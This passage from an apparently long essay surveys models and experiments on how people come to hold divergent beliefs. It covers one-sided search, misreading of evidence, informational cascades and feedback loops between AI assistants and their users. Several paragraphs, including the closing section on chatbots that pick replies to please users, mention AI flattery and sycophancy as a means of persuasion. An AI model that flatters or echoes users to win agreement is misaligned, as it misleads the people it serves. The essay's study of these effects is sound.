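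In a smaller study of 130 people, those who searched twice ended up no less attached to their initial beliefs than those who searched once. Asking people beforehand to imagine the results of the opposite search roughly halved the gap between those assigned to search for caffeine's benefits and those assigned to search for its risks, from 1.67 to 0.87 points on a seven-point scale.

Changing the results was more promising. In one study, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. Without telling them, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to give either the most relevant and accurate answer or a balanced answer of about the same length with several perspectives. People who got balanced answers had a more positive view of ageing minds afterward (3.98 against 3.40) and found the answers just as useful and relevant. A search engine that mixed in broader results had a similar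 effect on beliefs about caffeine. These studies show that broader answers can change the average belief, but not that people with different starting views came closer together. The evidence for that is the modest contrast between 0.64 and 0.55.

### The same problem with an unbiased assistant

Users can bring these problems into a conversation even when the assistant answers every question accurately. In the simplest case, a user stops using the assistant after one bad answer, as the first medical user did.

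Another user keeps asking questions but stops once she is satisfied. *How to incentivize self-interested agents to explore when they prefer to exploit?* (2024) gives an extreme example, in which the first person to try an option reports a result better than anyone expects from the alternative. Nobody then tries the alternative, even if it is better. In the vaccine example, suppose a user starts out 50% confident that vaccines are safe, receives impartial items and stops once she is 84% confident either way, which takes about 13 replies on average. If vaccines are safe, one in six such users stops at the wrong conclusion, and two such users reach opposite conclusions 28% of the time. Their reasoning is sound, since people who stop at 84% are right 84% of the time. If they continued until they were 99% confident, fewer than one in a hundred would reach the wrong conclusion. Early stopping therefore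 produces lasting disagreement, though neither side is certain.

Users who ask only for evidence on one side can become nearly certain of opposite conclusions. Suppose two users each start out 50% sure that vaccines are safe. If one asks only for evidence that they are safe and the other only for evidence that they are dangerous, twelve true replies can make each more than 99% sure of the view they asked about. Unlike someone who merely stops early, these users are making a mistake, because they overlook how their own questions affect the evidence they see. The prompts in Leung and Urminsky's study were half-successful, which suggests that people only partly correct for this.

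Conversations also give people plenty of information they didn't ask for. Assistants add caveats, as ChatGPT did about caffeine, and some rewrite the question. Leung and Urminsky found that Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing turned "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons", though inconsistently, and that one-sided caffeine queries still shifted beliefs. Circumstances also change what people ask. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* reports that most of the good results for learners who never explore on purpose come from problems where each round presents a new context.

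How much unrequested information a user needs to correct a wrong belief depends on how often she asks one-sided questions. Suppose a user is wrongly almost certain that vaccines are dangerous. Her neutral questions bring items favourable to vaccines 60% of the time, and her one-sided questions bring only unfavourable ones. If fewer than one in six of her questions are one-sided, she sees more favourable items than unfavourable ones in the long run and returns to the truth. If more are, she will probably stay wrong. Leung and Urminsky recorded that 9% to 34% of search terms were one-sided, a range that includes this threshold, although some of those terms leaned against the searcher's belief, and people who are nearly certain may ask more one-sided questions than most. If caveats mean that even her one-sided questions bring a favourable item 40% of the time, she recovers as long as fewer than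 half of her questions are one-sided.

This assumes that she gives full weight to items she didn't ask for. Leung and Urminsky expect broader answers to have less effect on people with strong views. A person who has stopped using the assistant also won't see its caveats, and she will learn that the assistant is good only if a friend, an employer or a later need brings her back.

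## Can the same evidence push two people apart if they began with the same beliefs?

In the examples so far, people moved apart because they saw different evidence. It is harder for the same evidence to push people apart. If two people start with the same belief, see the same items in the same order and apply the same fixed rule, they will always agree, however bad the rule is. They can move apart only by chance, for instance if one of them makes a mistake that the other doesn't.

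### Misreading unwelcome evidence

Rabin and Schrag (1999) modelled such lapses in *First Impressions Matter*. A person weighs two hypotheses, starting at even odds. When an item of evidence goes against the hypothesis she currently favours, she has a fixed chance of misreading it as support. She correctly reads items that support the hypothesis she favours, and she reads every item correctly when she considers the two hypotheses equally likely. She doesn't know that she misreads evidence, and she applies Bayes' rule correctly to what she thinks she saw.

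Suppose two such people follow the same news about vaccines, with the same likelihoods as before (3/5 and 2/5). The first item is unfavourable and takes both from 50% to 40%. The second is favourable. He reads it correctly and returns to 50%, but she misreads it and drops to 31%. The third is also favourable, and both read it correctly, so he rises to 60% and she returns to 40%. The fourth is unfavourable. He misreads it and rises to 69%, while she reads it correctly and falls to 31%. Each made one mistake in reading the same four items. Someone who read all four correctly would be back at 50%.

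Whether later evidence corrects them depends on how often they misread. If vaccines are safe, 60% of items are favourable. Someone who leans the wrong way and misreads a fraction *q* of these will see only 0.6 × (1 − *q*) of all items as favourable. If that is less than half, her error tends to grow, which happens when *q* is above 1/6. In general, if each item points to the truth with probability *θ*, endless evidence can leave her certain of the wrong answer when

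*q* > 1 − 1/(2*θ*)

The limit on one-sided questions in the vaccine example was also one in six, because a misread item and a one-sided answer distort her tally equally. Below that limit, she always reaches the truth eventually. The table shows what happens above it. Rabin and Schrag calculated most of the second column, and the rest follows from their formula.

| Unwelcome items she misreads | Chance of ending up wrongly certain | If the first item is misleading | If the first item is accurate |
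|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 18% | 33% | 8% |
| 1 in 3 | 26% | 51% | 9% |
| 1 in 2 | 34% | 72% | 8% |
| 3 in 4 | 38% | 89% | 4% |
| All | 40% | 100% | 0% |

The first item matters much more here than in the conversation with belief-conditioned evidence, where it only changed a user's chance of ending up wrong from 50% to 40% or 60%. Two people who misread half of all unwelcome items and follow separate news about the same vaccines end up certain of opposite answers 45% of the time. This is less likely, but still possible, when they follow the same news.

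People get stuck more easily when the evidence is weak. If 90% of items point to the truth, a person has to misread 44% of the unwelcome ones before she can get stuck on the wrong answer, but if only 55% do, misreading 9% is enough. In an example from Rabin and Schrag, someone starts out 60% confident in the wrong answer, sees evidence about as weak as in the 55% case, and misreads a third of the unwelcome items. She has a 79% chance of never recovering. Rabin and Schrag expected similar results if people overlooked unwelcome evidence instead of misreading it. They were right, though in the vaccine example a person would have to overlook one unwelcome item in three to get stuck, compared with misreading one in six.

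These people's error shows in how their beliefs change, unlike that of the user whose assistant selects her evidence. A person at 60% who misreads half of the unwelcome items will be at 64.6%, on average, after the next item, so her belief is not a fair process and a measure like the Martingale Score could detect the error. Rabin and Schrag prove that she is also overconfident on average. In an extreme case, a person who thinks she has seen four items for a claim and three against it is 75% confident, but someone who knew how severe her bias was would put the claim at only 39%. She has probably favoured the claim most of the time, and during that time any item she read as contrary really was contrary, but she may have misread some of the items she counted as support.

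An experiment by Darley and Gross, which Rabin and Schrag describe, comes close to testing this. Seventy students watched a video of a nine-year-old girl playing. For some, the video and a fact sheet suggested that her family was well-off, and for others that it was poor. Some students judged her reading level at that point, and the two groups' estimates differed by only 0.4 of a school grade. Others first watched a second video, the same for everyone, in which the girl answered questions with mixed success. Among these students, the gap between the groups was wider. The students had no earlier opinion of the girl, so an arbitrary first impression was enough to make the same ambiguous evidence divide them. But the experiment doesn't show how often people misread a given item, so we can't say whether that rate is above or below one in six.

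### Storing a guess as a fact

Rabin and Schrag don't explain why anyone would misread evidence. *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2017) suggests that the cause is limited memory. In its model, some evidence clearly favours A, some clearly favours B, and some is ambiguous. A person interprets ambiguous evidence according to her current leaning and remembers only the interpretation, which she later counts as if the evidence had been clear. If she remembered that the evidence was ambiguous, she would ignore it and eventually find the truth.

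In their example, clear items point to the truth two times in three. Two people, one 75% confident in A and the other 25%, see the same twelve signals:

A, ambiguous, nothing, ambiguous, B, A, ambiguous, A, nothing, ambiguous, ambiguous, B

The clear items favour A by three to two. The first person remembers eight items for A and two for B, which raises her confidence in A to 99.5%. The second remembers three for A and seven for B, and falls to 2%.

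The proof that two such people can become permanently certain of opposite answers assumes that they disagree from the start, as these two did. If they had begun with the same belief, they would have interpreted every item alike. But they can still diverge if they receive the items in different orders. Suppose both start at 51%. One gets the twelve signals as listed, and the other gets the two clear B items first, then the ambiguous ones, then the three clear A items. Under the same rule, the first person ends up at 98.5% and the second at 6%. Order matters because an early item determines how a person interprets later ones.

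The condition for lasting error is the same as Rabin and Schrag's, with the share of ambiguous items in place of *q*. If the clear items are as weak as those in the vaccine example, the condition is met when a little more than one in six of an assistant's replies are ambiguous, which is a low share for an assistant that hedges.

In another version of the model, each item is a noisy measurement of some quantity, and the person shifts each measurement towards her current estimate before averaging it in. If she trusts her prior as much as a single measurement, her prior permanently keeps a weight of one half in her estimate. Her first measurement keeps a weight of one sixth, whereas a Bayesian's would count for less and less as more data arrived. She therefore settles on a wrong estimate, though not an extreme one, however much data she sees.

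Fryer and colleagues show that interpreting ambiguous items according to one's leaning is close to the best rule for impatient people, who have to act on each item immediately. A patient person does better to interpret such items by tossing a coin at first, and to follow her leaning only once she has seen enough.

They also tested the idea on 608 people, who rated their beliefs about climate change and the death penalty, read six research summaries on each topic, and said which way each summary pointed. People at opposite ends of the range of prior beliefs differed by 0.8 standard deviations in how they read the summaries. This supports the first half of the model. The evidence for polarization is weaker. More than half of the participants moved away from the average belief on at least one topic, but each person had two chances to do so. Beliefs became significantly more spread out on climate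 change, but not on the death penalty.

### Looking harder for flaws

*Rational Polarization* (Dorst, 2023) begins with the observation that people can often predict how their own beliefs will change, which a fair process rules out. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Oxford and Harvard for graduate school. Most students at Oxford accepted the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, while most at Harvard rejected it. Cohen had no opinion yet, but he could predict which one he would form at each place. Dorst argues that beliefs acquired this way can be rational, even though they look irrational. The argument is roughly as follows.

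1. An update is rational if the person can expect it to make her beliefs more accurate.
2. Some evidence is ambiguous, in the sense that even a rational person can't be sure how confident it should make her. (Fryer and colleagues use the word differently, for items that favour neither side.)
3. Searching an argument for a flaw gives clear evidence if she finds one and ambiguous evidence if she doesn't. Confidence that there is a flaw therefore rises a lot after a success and falls only a little after a failure, so on average it goes up.
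4. People are better at finding flaws in evidence against their own views, so examining that evidence is usually their best way to become more accurate.
5. They later forget the details of each search and keep the conclusion.

A long series of such searches then makes people extreme in a direction they could have predicted, even though each search was sensible.

The third step carries most of the weight, and Dorst illustrates it with word puzzles. Someone tosses a coin and shows Haley a string of letters with blanks, such as P_A_ET. If the coin landed heads, some English word fits (here, "planet"). If it landed tails, none does. When a word exists, she finds it half the time and becomes certain of heads. When no word exists, her confidence should fall to 1/3. So far this is ordinary Bayesian learning, but Dorst adds that a string with a hidden solution often looks like a word, and that if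 she misses the word, this hunch should raise her confidence to 2/3. Her average confidence in heads is then

1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 58%

Without the hunch it would be exactly 50%. After a hundred puzzles, she would typically be about 97% sure that more than half of the coins had landed heads. Thomas, whose strings have a solution only if the coin lands tails, would be just as sure of the opposite. Both started at 50% and reasoned well, at least by Dorst's standard.

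Dorst tested this on real people. Those with Haley's version of the task averaged 57.7% confidence in heads, and those with Thomas's version averaged 36.3%. When the participants drew marbles from urns instead, so that the evidence was sometimes weak but never ambiguous, the two groups diverged much less. This shows that a one-sided search can separate people who start at even odds. The participants may not have been rational, though, since people who ignored a failed search would produce a similar gap.

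The philosopher Thomas Kelly had already defended selective scrutiny, but only for people who don't realize they are doing it. If you know that you looked for flaws on only one side, finding them there should not impress you, and failing to find any should count against your view. Dorst replies that a failed search is ambiguous, so even if you know you were selective, you can't tell how much the failure should change your view.

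Haley is more confident when there is a word she missed than when there is none, so a Bayesian might also object that she must be able to detect some difference between the two cases and ought to take it fully into account. Dorst thinks this objection assumes too much about self-knowledge, because people can respond to a cue without being sure they have noticed it. Anyone who finds that claim about cues implausible will reject the second step.

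Dorst concedes most to an objection about the fifth step. A single search can shift a person's average belief while improving her accuracy on every question. But a long series of searches that predictably makes her extreme can't improve her accuracy on every question, because at the outset she would expect her final opinion to be less accurate than her present one. Dorst therefore requires each update to improve accuracy only on the questions the person cares about, which allows her to forget the puzzles themselves. Dorst accepts that some readers will refuse to call this fully rational, and conjectures that the result would disappear if the person also had to stay accurate about what it was rational for her to think.

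This mechanism isn't quite a case of the same evidence pushing people apart, because two people who receive the same pair of studies but examine different ones end up knowing different things. An assistant might also weaken the fourth step, since it can look for flaws in a study whichever side the study favours. The user would still have to ask it to check the study whose conclusion they like.

### Judging the claim and the source together

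*Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (Slate Star Codex, 2020) illustrates how people judge sources. If a friend in Berkeley says she saw a coyote near her house, you believe her, because coyotes live in the hills nearby. If she says she saw a polar bear, you conclude she is mistaken, lying or hallucinating. You can reasonably let your existing beliefs affect how much you trust a source. You should therefore trust an assistant somewhat more if it agrees with you early on, and its later claims should move you more.

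This alone doesn't make identical people disagree. A Bayesian who keeps track of the claim and the source together reaches the same conclusion whatever order the messages arrive in. Order matters if she takes the shortcut modeled in *Dimensionality and Disagreement* (Loh and Phelan, 2017), where learners hold a separate probability for each of two unknowns and forget how the two are connected.

This shortcut can be applied to trust. For example, an assistant tells a woman every day that vaccines are safe, and later each day a friend tells her that they are dangerous. She starts out 50% confident that vaccines are safe and gives each source a 50% chance of being reliable. A reliable source is right 80% of the time, and an unreliable one is right 50% of the time.

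The assistant's first message raises her confidence that vaccines are safe to 65%. Her friend's message brings it back to 50%, but because that message contradicted what she believed at that moment, her trust in the friend falls to 45%. The next day the friend's message has slightly less effect, and she ends the day at 52%. Her confidence reaches 66% after five days and 98.5% after ten, by which point her trust is 86% in the assistant and 1% in her friend. Someone exactly like her who hears the friend first each day ends up 98.5% sure that vaccines are dangerous.

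She was wrong to count the 65% against her friend, because it came entirely from what the assistant had told her. If she had remembered that, she would have weighed one source's word against the other's, ended every day at 50%, and trusted both equally.

In some other models, trust depends directly on agreement. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) describes work by O'Connor and Weatherall in which members of a community give less weight to evidence from people who disagree with them, and can then stay divided for a long time. A user might also try to judge from an assistant's replies how sycophantic it is, which would limit how much its agreement raises the user's trust.

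There is some evidence that people judge human advisers this way. In *Learning and Confirmation Bias*, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018) studied how clients form opinions of financial advisers and concluded that confirmation bias reinforces the effect of a first impression. Almost two thirds of participants in their experiment made choices that fit a model of limited memory, in which people use unclear signals to confirm what they already believe.

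### How trust in an AI's accuracy changes

AI assistants are a different case because people seem to trust them from the beginning. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them, one at a time, with an AI. In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much influence the AI still had.

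When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the AI 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without this feedback, they evidently could not tell a good assistant from a bad one by talking to it. The AI that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and the one that had always been right 38%, and Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive.

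Trust was high in the first conversations and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes; a good record did not raise it. If this holds generally, a visible early error matters more than early agreement, as with the medical user who went back to a website after one useless answer. However, Jones and colleagues varied whether the AI was right, rather than whether it agreed with the participant, so they did not directly test whether agreement earns trust. They found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

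An early impression also carries over from one kind of task to another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction*, gave 240 people a simulated AI for checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images, whose accuracy differed by task. People who finished one task with 10 points more confidence in the AI started the next with 3 to 4 points more. Biswas and colleagues call these expectations path-dependent and argue that a rational user would start afresh with each task. That seems too strict, since the same system was presumably doing all three tasks. The effect also fades. If the carry-over stayed at this rate and nothing else changed, a 10-point difference would shrink to between 1 and 2 points by the third task.

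Slow correction within a task might preserve an early impression. Participants in this experiment saw after every trial whether the AI had been right, but adjusted their beliefs about half as much as Bayes' rule required. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) later found in *The Belief Update Gate* that this average combined two kinds of response. In 67% of trials people didn't change their reported belief, and when they did change it, they moved by nearly the full Bayesian amount. Some of those who reported no change may have made small adjustments that they didn't bother to enter. Participants did still correct their beliefs, though, and they had feedback on every trial, which someone asking an assistant about history or politics rarely gets.

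### Models that start with a disagreement

Several well-known models of polarization require people who already differ in some way. Nielsen and Stewart's two polling experts, for example, disagreed about which candidate was stronger. Dorst notes that people also diverge after seeing the same evidence in models by Jern, Chang and Kemp and by Henderson and Gebharter, but those people already disagree about how causes work or which sources are reliable.

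In Loh and Phelan's main example, two economists see middling growth after a government stimulus. In the simplest version, this result means either that the economy was strong and the stimulus failed, or that the economy was weak and the stimulus worked. Suppose one economist was 60% confident that the economy was strong and 40% confident that the stimulus would work, and the other had these numbers reversed. Each becomes 69% confident in the explanation they favoured and 31% in the other. If such results are common enough, more data can make both economists certain and leave them in permanent disagreement. This can happen even if their initial beliefs are close, as long as they differ on which explanation is more likely.

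Loh and Phelan contrast this with a model by Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, in which people disagree about both the truth and what evidence they would expect to see if each answer were true. These people can keep disagreeing no matter how much evidence they share. Freeborn and colleagues describe another model in which people agree on how their beliefs are connected and how reliable the evidence is, but still move apart on particular claims because of other beliefs they already hold.

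Shared evidence may have had this effect on Americans in 2018, when Christine Blasey Ford and Brett Kavanaugh testified before the Senate. Freeborn and colleagues cite polls in which the share of people unsure whom to believe fell from 42% before the hearing to 22% a few days after. The share who believed Ford rose from 32% to 45%, and the share who believed Kavanaugh rose from 26% to 33%. By then, 73% of Democrats believed Ford and 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh.

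Chance may have created the differences that these models start from. Suppose two people both think there is a 50% chance that vaccines are safe, and one early reply from an assistant moves one to 60% and the other to 40%. They then read the same news, half of it ambiguous, and interpret it as Fryer and colleagues propose, tossing a coin when they are at exactly 50%. If vaccines are safe, they end up certain of opposite answers 64% of the time. If the first reply had moved both to 60%, this would happen only about 5% of the time, because they would have to fall back to 50% together and then their coins would have to land differently.

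The chance event can be unrelated to the claim. Dorst traces his own politics to the night he left outside a bench that he and his friends used to sneak out of a window. His parents caught him, and he became studious and went to a liberal university, while some of his friends stayed in conservative towns. In his account, they therefore learned to spot different flaws in arguments about guns, though none of them had held a strong opinion on the subject before. With an assistant, the equivalent might be an early conversation about an unrelated topic, if the user learned from it which objections to look for or how much to trust the replies.

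## Does learning from a shared source pull people apart or together?

In the models so far, people learned mostly from their own evidence or their own assistant. But people also learn from what others have decided, and millions consult the same few assistants. A shared source tends to make its users more alike. The answer they agree on can still depend on chance, so two groups that learn separately may settle on opposite answers.

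### Following the people in front

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes a hundred people who choose, one after another, between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. They all know that A has a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has a private tip. The tips are equally reliable, and 99 of them favour B.

The one person with a tip for A happens to arrive first, and goes to A. The second person works out what the first one's tip must have been. It cancels her own tip for B, which leaves her with the original 51%, so she goes to A as well. She would have gone there whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position as she was. All hundred people end up at A, although their combined tips make it practically certain that B is better. If the person who came first had arrived anywhere else in the line, nearly everyone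 would have gone to B.

Economists call it an informational cascade when people do best to copy their predecessors and ignore their own information. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) calculates how often a cascade settles on the wrong choice.

Their model fits the vaccine example. Suppose parents decide in turn whether to vaccinate their children. They all start out 50% confident that vaccines are safe. Each has privately seen one item of evidence, which points to the truth with probability 3/5, as before. They can see what earlier parents decided but not why. Each parent vaccinates if she thinks vaccines are more likely safe than not, and tosses a coin if she is at exactly 50%.

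1. The first parent follows her own item. Say it is favourable, and she vaccinates.
2. The second parent infers that the first one's item was favourable. If his own is favourable too, he vaccinates. If it is unfavourable, the two cancel, and he tosses a coin.
3. If both have vaccinated, the third parent knows that the first item was favourable and that the second probably was. This alone puts her at 63%. An unfavourable item of her own would lower that only to 53%, so she vaccinates either way.
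4. The fourth parent learns nothing from the third one's choice and therefore does the same, as does everyone after him.

If the first two parents choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third parent is in the same position as the first. When vaccines are safe, the first two both vaccinate 48% of the time, both refuse 28% of the time, and split 24% of the time. Each split restarts the process with the same odds, so the chance that everyone ends up refusing is 0.28 ÷ (1 − 0.24), or 37%. A parent who looked only at her own item would be wrong 40% of the time, so seeing the choices of a thousand earlier parents hardly helps. If she could see their items instead, she would almost certainly be right.

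After the first few decisions, every parent in the queue makes the same choice. But in two towns with the same facts and equally sensible parents, the queues would settle on opposite choices 47% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues set out to explain this pattern, in which behaviour is so uniform within a school or country and so different between schools or countries.

But nobody in the queue is close to certain. Public belief stays at 63% no matter how many people join, because the later choices carry no information. A single unfavourable item that everybody sees would lower it to 53%, and the next parent's own item would affect their choice again. So cascades are easy to break, unlike lock-in, where people are nearly certain. In one of Bikhchandani and colleagues' examples, each private item is right 75% of the time, and the thousandth person is in the correct cascade with probability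 0.81. Releasing an average of one public item per thousand people raises this to 0.86, and releasing ten raises it to 0.98. But a weak public item released before anyone has chosen can leave some people worse off, because it makes the early choices less informative.

Banerjee argues that if the diners did not yet know their places in the line, they might all agree to stop the first few from seeing what anyone else had chosen. Those few would follow their own tips, and everyone behind them would benefit.

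### Running the same history several times

Outside the laboratory, a society has only one history, so nobody can check whether its customs might have turned out differently. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, ran several histories at once on a website called the Music Lab, where 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others belonged to one of eight "worlds" and also saw how many times earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song, with all counts starting at zero. In each of two experiments, about 700 people entered each world, and about 1,400 chose without seeing any counts.

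In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than among people who chose independently. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over the page. A song's quality, measured by its popularity among the independent listeners, still had some effect. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but Salganik and colleagues report that almost any other result was possible. They add that someone who saw only one world would find its hits predictable in retrospect, since everyone there seems to agree.

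Downloading a song expresses a taste rather than a belief. In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) ran a similar experiment with political opinions. They asked 2,271 American Democrats and Republicans whether they agreed with 20 statements on unfamiliar issues, such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies. In eight of the ten worlds, participants could see which party's members had so far been more likely to agree with each statement. Participants in the other two could not.

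This information widened the gap between the parties. Depending on how strongly participants identified with their party, the average gap in agreement was 21 to 29 percentage points in the eight worlds with influence, compared with about 10 in the two without it. But chance largely determined which party took which side. On 13 of the 20 issues, the parties swapped sides from one world to another. For instance, most Democrats agreed with a statement about students' character and most Republicans disagreed in one world, while the reverse happened in four others. The gap among the first ten people to answer predicted the gap among everyone after them quite well (a correlation of 0.67). The gap in the worlds without influence, which reflects party members' own views of the statements, predicted it poorly (0.18).

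A second version, with 2,310 people, gave weaker results. Participants could win $100 by predicting which party would be more likely to agree, and had to pick an explanation for the existing split before giving their own opinion. Macy and colleagues expected this to strengthen the influence of earlier answers, but 38% of the predictions went against those answers, perhaps because people had started thinking about the statements. The first ten movers' answers now predicted the outcome less well (0.42) than answers from the worlds without influence did (0.69).

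The members of each party came to agree with one another, the two parties moved apart, and chance determined which position each party took. All of this came from one piece of information that everyone in a world shared, but that people used differently because they belonged to different parties. The split therefore required an existing difference, as it does in the models that start with a disagreement.

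### Do the accidents last?

van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, doubts that such accidents usually survive. An inferior option can stay on top only if people choose it at least as often as their predecessors did. Suppose only 15% of people would choose it on their own, but by luck 95% of the early choosers picked it. If later people go halfway between their own preferences and the crowd's, 55% of them will choose it. That is still a majority, but it dilutes the early lead, so the next people see a weaker signal and follow it less often. Eventually the better option wins.

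Van de Rijt reexamined six earlier experiments and found that people did not follow others strongly enough to lock in a bad choice. In Solomon Asch's conformity studies, 37% of answers matched an obviously wrong answer when everyone else in the room had given it, but only 9% did when one other person had answered correctly. In laboratory versions of the cascade model, people gave their own information more weight than the model assumes, so bad choices did not spread as predicted. In a new, longer experiment, the better option became dominant in every trial.

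Researchers disagree about whether the Music Lab experiment would have turned out differently with more participants. Salganik and colleagues judged that their results would not have changed much, since their measure of unpredictability had levelled off. Van de Rijt found that songs' popularity in the experiment's worlds was still moving closer to their quality when the experiment ended.

Macy and colleagues designed their experiment with this objection in mind, and when they tested for the same kind of correction, they found none. Participants saw which party was ahead but not by how much, so a few dissenters could not weaken the signal unless they reversed the lead. An assistant that tells users what "most experts" think, without a figure, gives the same kind of signal. The disagreement therefore seems to be more about conditions than facts. Early accidents fade when people can judge the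 options for themselves and see how divided others are, and they are more likely to last when people can do neither.

### When the source learns from its followers

Unlike a restaurant crowd, an AI assistant may change after it has persuaded someone. Developers train new versions on what people write and which replies they prefer, and earlier versions have already influenced both. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model this feedback loop in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*.

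In the model, users and one assistant estimate the same unknown quantity. At each step, every user takes a private measurement with some random error. She combines her measurements with the assistant's latest estimate, and the assistant combines all the users' estimates. Confidence is the precision of an estimate (one divided by its variance), which adds up over independent measurements much as log-odds do over independent evidence.

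Everyone mistakenly treats what they hear as independent. A user's estimate influences the assistant's, which then seems to confirm hers, and hers influences the assistant's again. Neither side can easily tell that it is hearing its own opinion, because no single reply repeats anything.

How much damage this does depends on trust. Qiu and colleagues represent trust as a matrix with a row and a column for each participant. The number in row *i* and column *j* is the weight *i* gives to *j*'s reported confidence. A weight of 0 means *i* ignores the report, a weight of 1 means *i* takes it at face value, and anything in between means *i* discounts it. One of the *N* participants is the assistant. It gives each user a weight of λ₁, and each user gives it a weight of λ₂. All other entries are 0 because the users don't talk to one another.

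To see what the loop does, follow one unit of the assistant's confidence. Each user adds λ₂ of it to her own, and the assistant then takes back λ₁λ₂ from each of the *N* − 1 users. After one round trip the unit has become (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. The threshold is therefore

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ = 1

With 100 users, both weights need to be only 0.1 for each round trip to return the full original unit. If both are 0.09, each round trip returns 0.81 units, and the original and its echoes add up to about 5.3 units. Everyone is then overconfident, but new measurements keep their influence and the estimates still converge on the truth. If both weights are 0.11, each round trip returns 1.21 units, and after fifty trips the original unit has grown almost 14,000-fold. New measurements arrive at a steady rate, so the exponentially growing early ones outweigh them. The group becomes ever more certain of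 an estimate that depends mainly on the errors in its first measurements. This is full path dependence, because the same measurements in a different order would have given a different result.

Qiu and colleagues prove that above the threshold the group has no chance of settling on the true value. They describe this as lock-in to a false belief, where "false" means only that the estimate isn't exactly right. With weights of 0.11, and an assistant that takes no measurements of its own, the final estimate is about as accurate as if every user had taken 21 measurements and then stopped. A hundred users would have 2,100 measurements between them, so the typical error would be about 2% of that of a single measurement. The greater danger is that users become certain of the estimate. If the early users all shared a misconception, their errors would not cancel, and later evidence could not correct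 them.

The threshold is also harder to reach than it looks for an assistant with millions of users. Qiu and colleagues note that people give each voice less weight as a group grows. If the assistant does the same, so that its users' combined weight stays fixed, the number of users no longer affects whether the threshold is reached. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the assistant learns independently of people, both of which would pull estimates towards the truth. And if the assistant learns from its users only when its developer trains a new version, fifty round trips would take many years.

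### Simulated users and real ones

Qiu and colleagues simulated the loop in ordinary language by having a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The topics included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority" that they believed was an expert but that based its opinion on theirs. On all four topics, they converged on an extreme position, about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the Ginsburg run, they started in two opposed camps, and after 200 rounds nearly everyone was at about 0.9.

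The model predicts the convergence, but the opinions may be extreme because the prompt for updating them told the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance and not to call the issue complex. The simulated people also received no evidence from outside the group, so the simulation cannot show whether it would have corrected them.

To study real users, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had over about a year on a site offering free access to ChatGPT. They extracted concepts from the conversations, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured diversity as the typical distance between two randomly chosen concepts. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. If the loop narrows people's thinking, diversity should fall over time, and fall faster after each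 switch to a version trained on newer human data.

The first prediction held for only one of the two models. The diversity of these value-laden concepts fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5-turbo, and both trends were statistically significant. When Qiu and colleagues counted all concepts, diversity fell for both models. Diversity also tended to rise with use among light users of the site and to fall among the heaviest users. Qiu and colleagues suggest that new users discover more things to do with a chatbot, and that people who find it unhelpful leave, which would distort the comparison.

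The second prediction had more support. On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three version changes with data. At the last one, though, most of the other measures showed no significant change, and one pointed upwards. When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures suggested that version changes reduced diversity, but only two results were significant.

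Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and it does not establish the hypothesis. People can write about fewer subjects without agreeing more about any of them, and people who agree need not be wrong. A new version of a chatbot might also change what people use it for, without any feedback loop through the training data.

### One loop or many

Qiu and colleagues remark that tailoring a model to each user would only shrink the echo chamber to the size of one person. In their model, the threshold for a single user is λ₁λ₂ = 1, which means that she and her assistant must, on balance, take each other's reports at face value. That is much more trust than a crowd of 100 needs. But if they do pass the threshold, nobody else's errors cancel hers. At the same 1.21 units per round trip, her final estimate is typically off by 22% of the error in a single measurement, ten times as much as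 when 100 users share an assistant. A hundred users with an assistant each would become certain of a hundred different values, instead of the single value they would settle on if they shared one.

People who all use the same model may therefore come to share the same wrong beliefs, while personalization and separate conversation histories make their beliefs more likely to diverge. Assistants that remember their users make divergence more likely, and so might a market in which different communities rely on different models, each trained on its own users.

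The experiment by Macy and colleagues suggests that one model could also have both effects at once. If the model told Democrats what other Democrats thought and Republicans what other Republicans thought, each party would probably become more uniform and the parties would move further apart, even on questions where neither had held a view before.

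## What do models of a person talking with a sycophantic chatbot predict?

A chatbot that picks each reply to please its user can feed that person's own opinions back to them within a single conversation, without the many users or training cycles a developer would need to produce the same effect. Two groups have modelled such conversations directly.

### One round of conversation

Chandra and colleagues divide each round of the conversation about vaccines into four steps.

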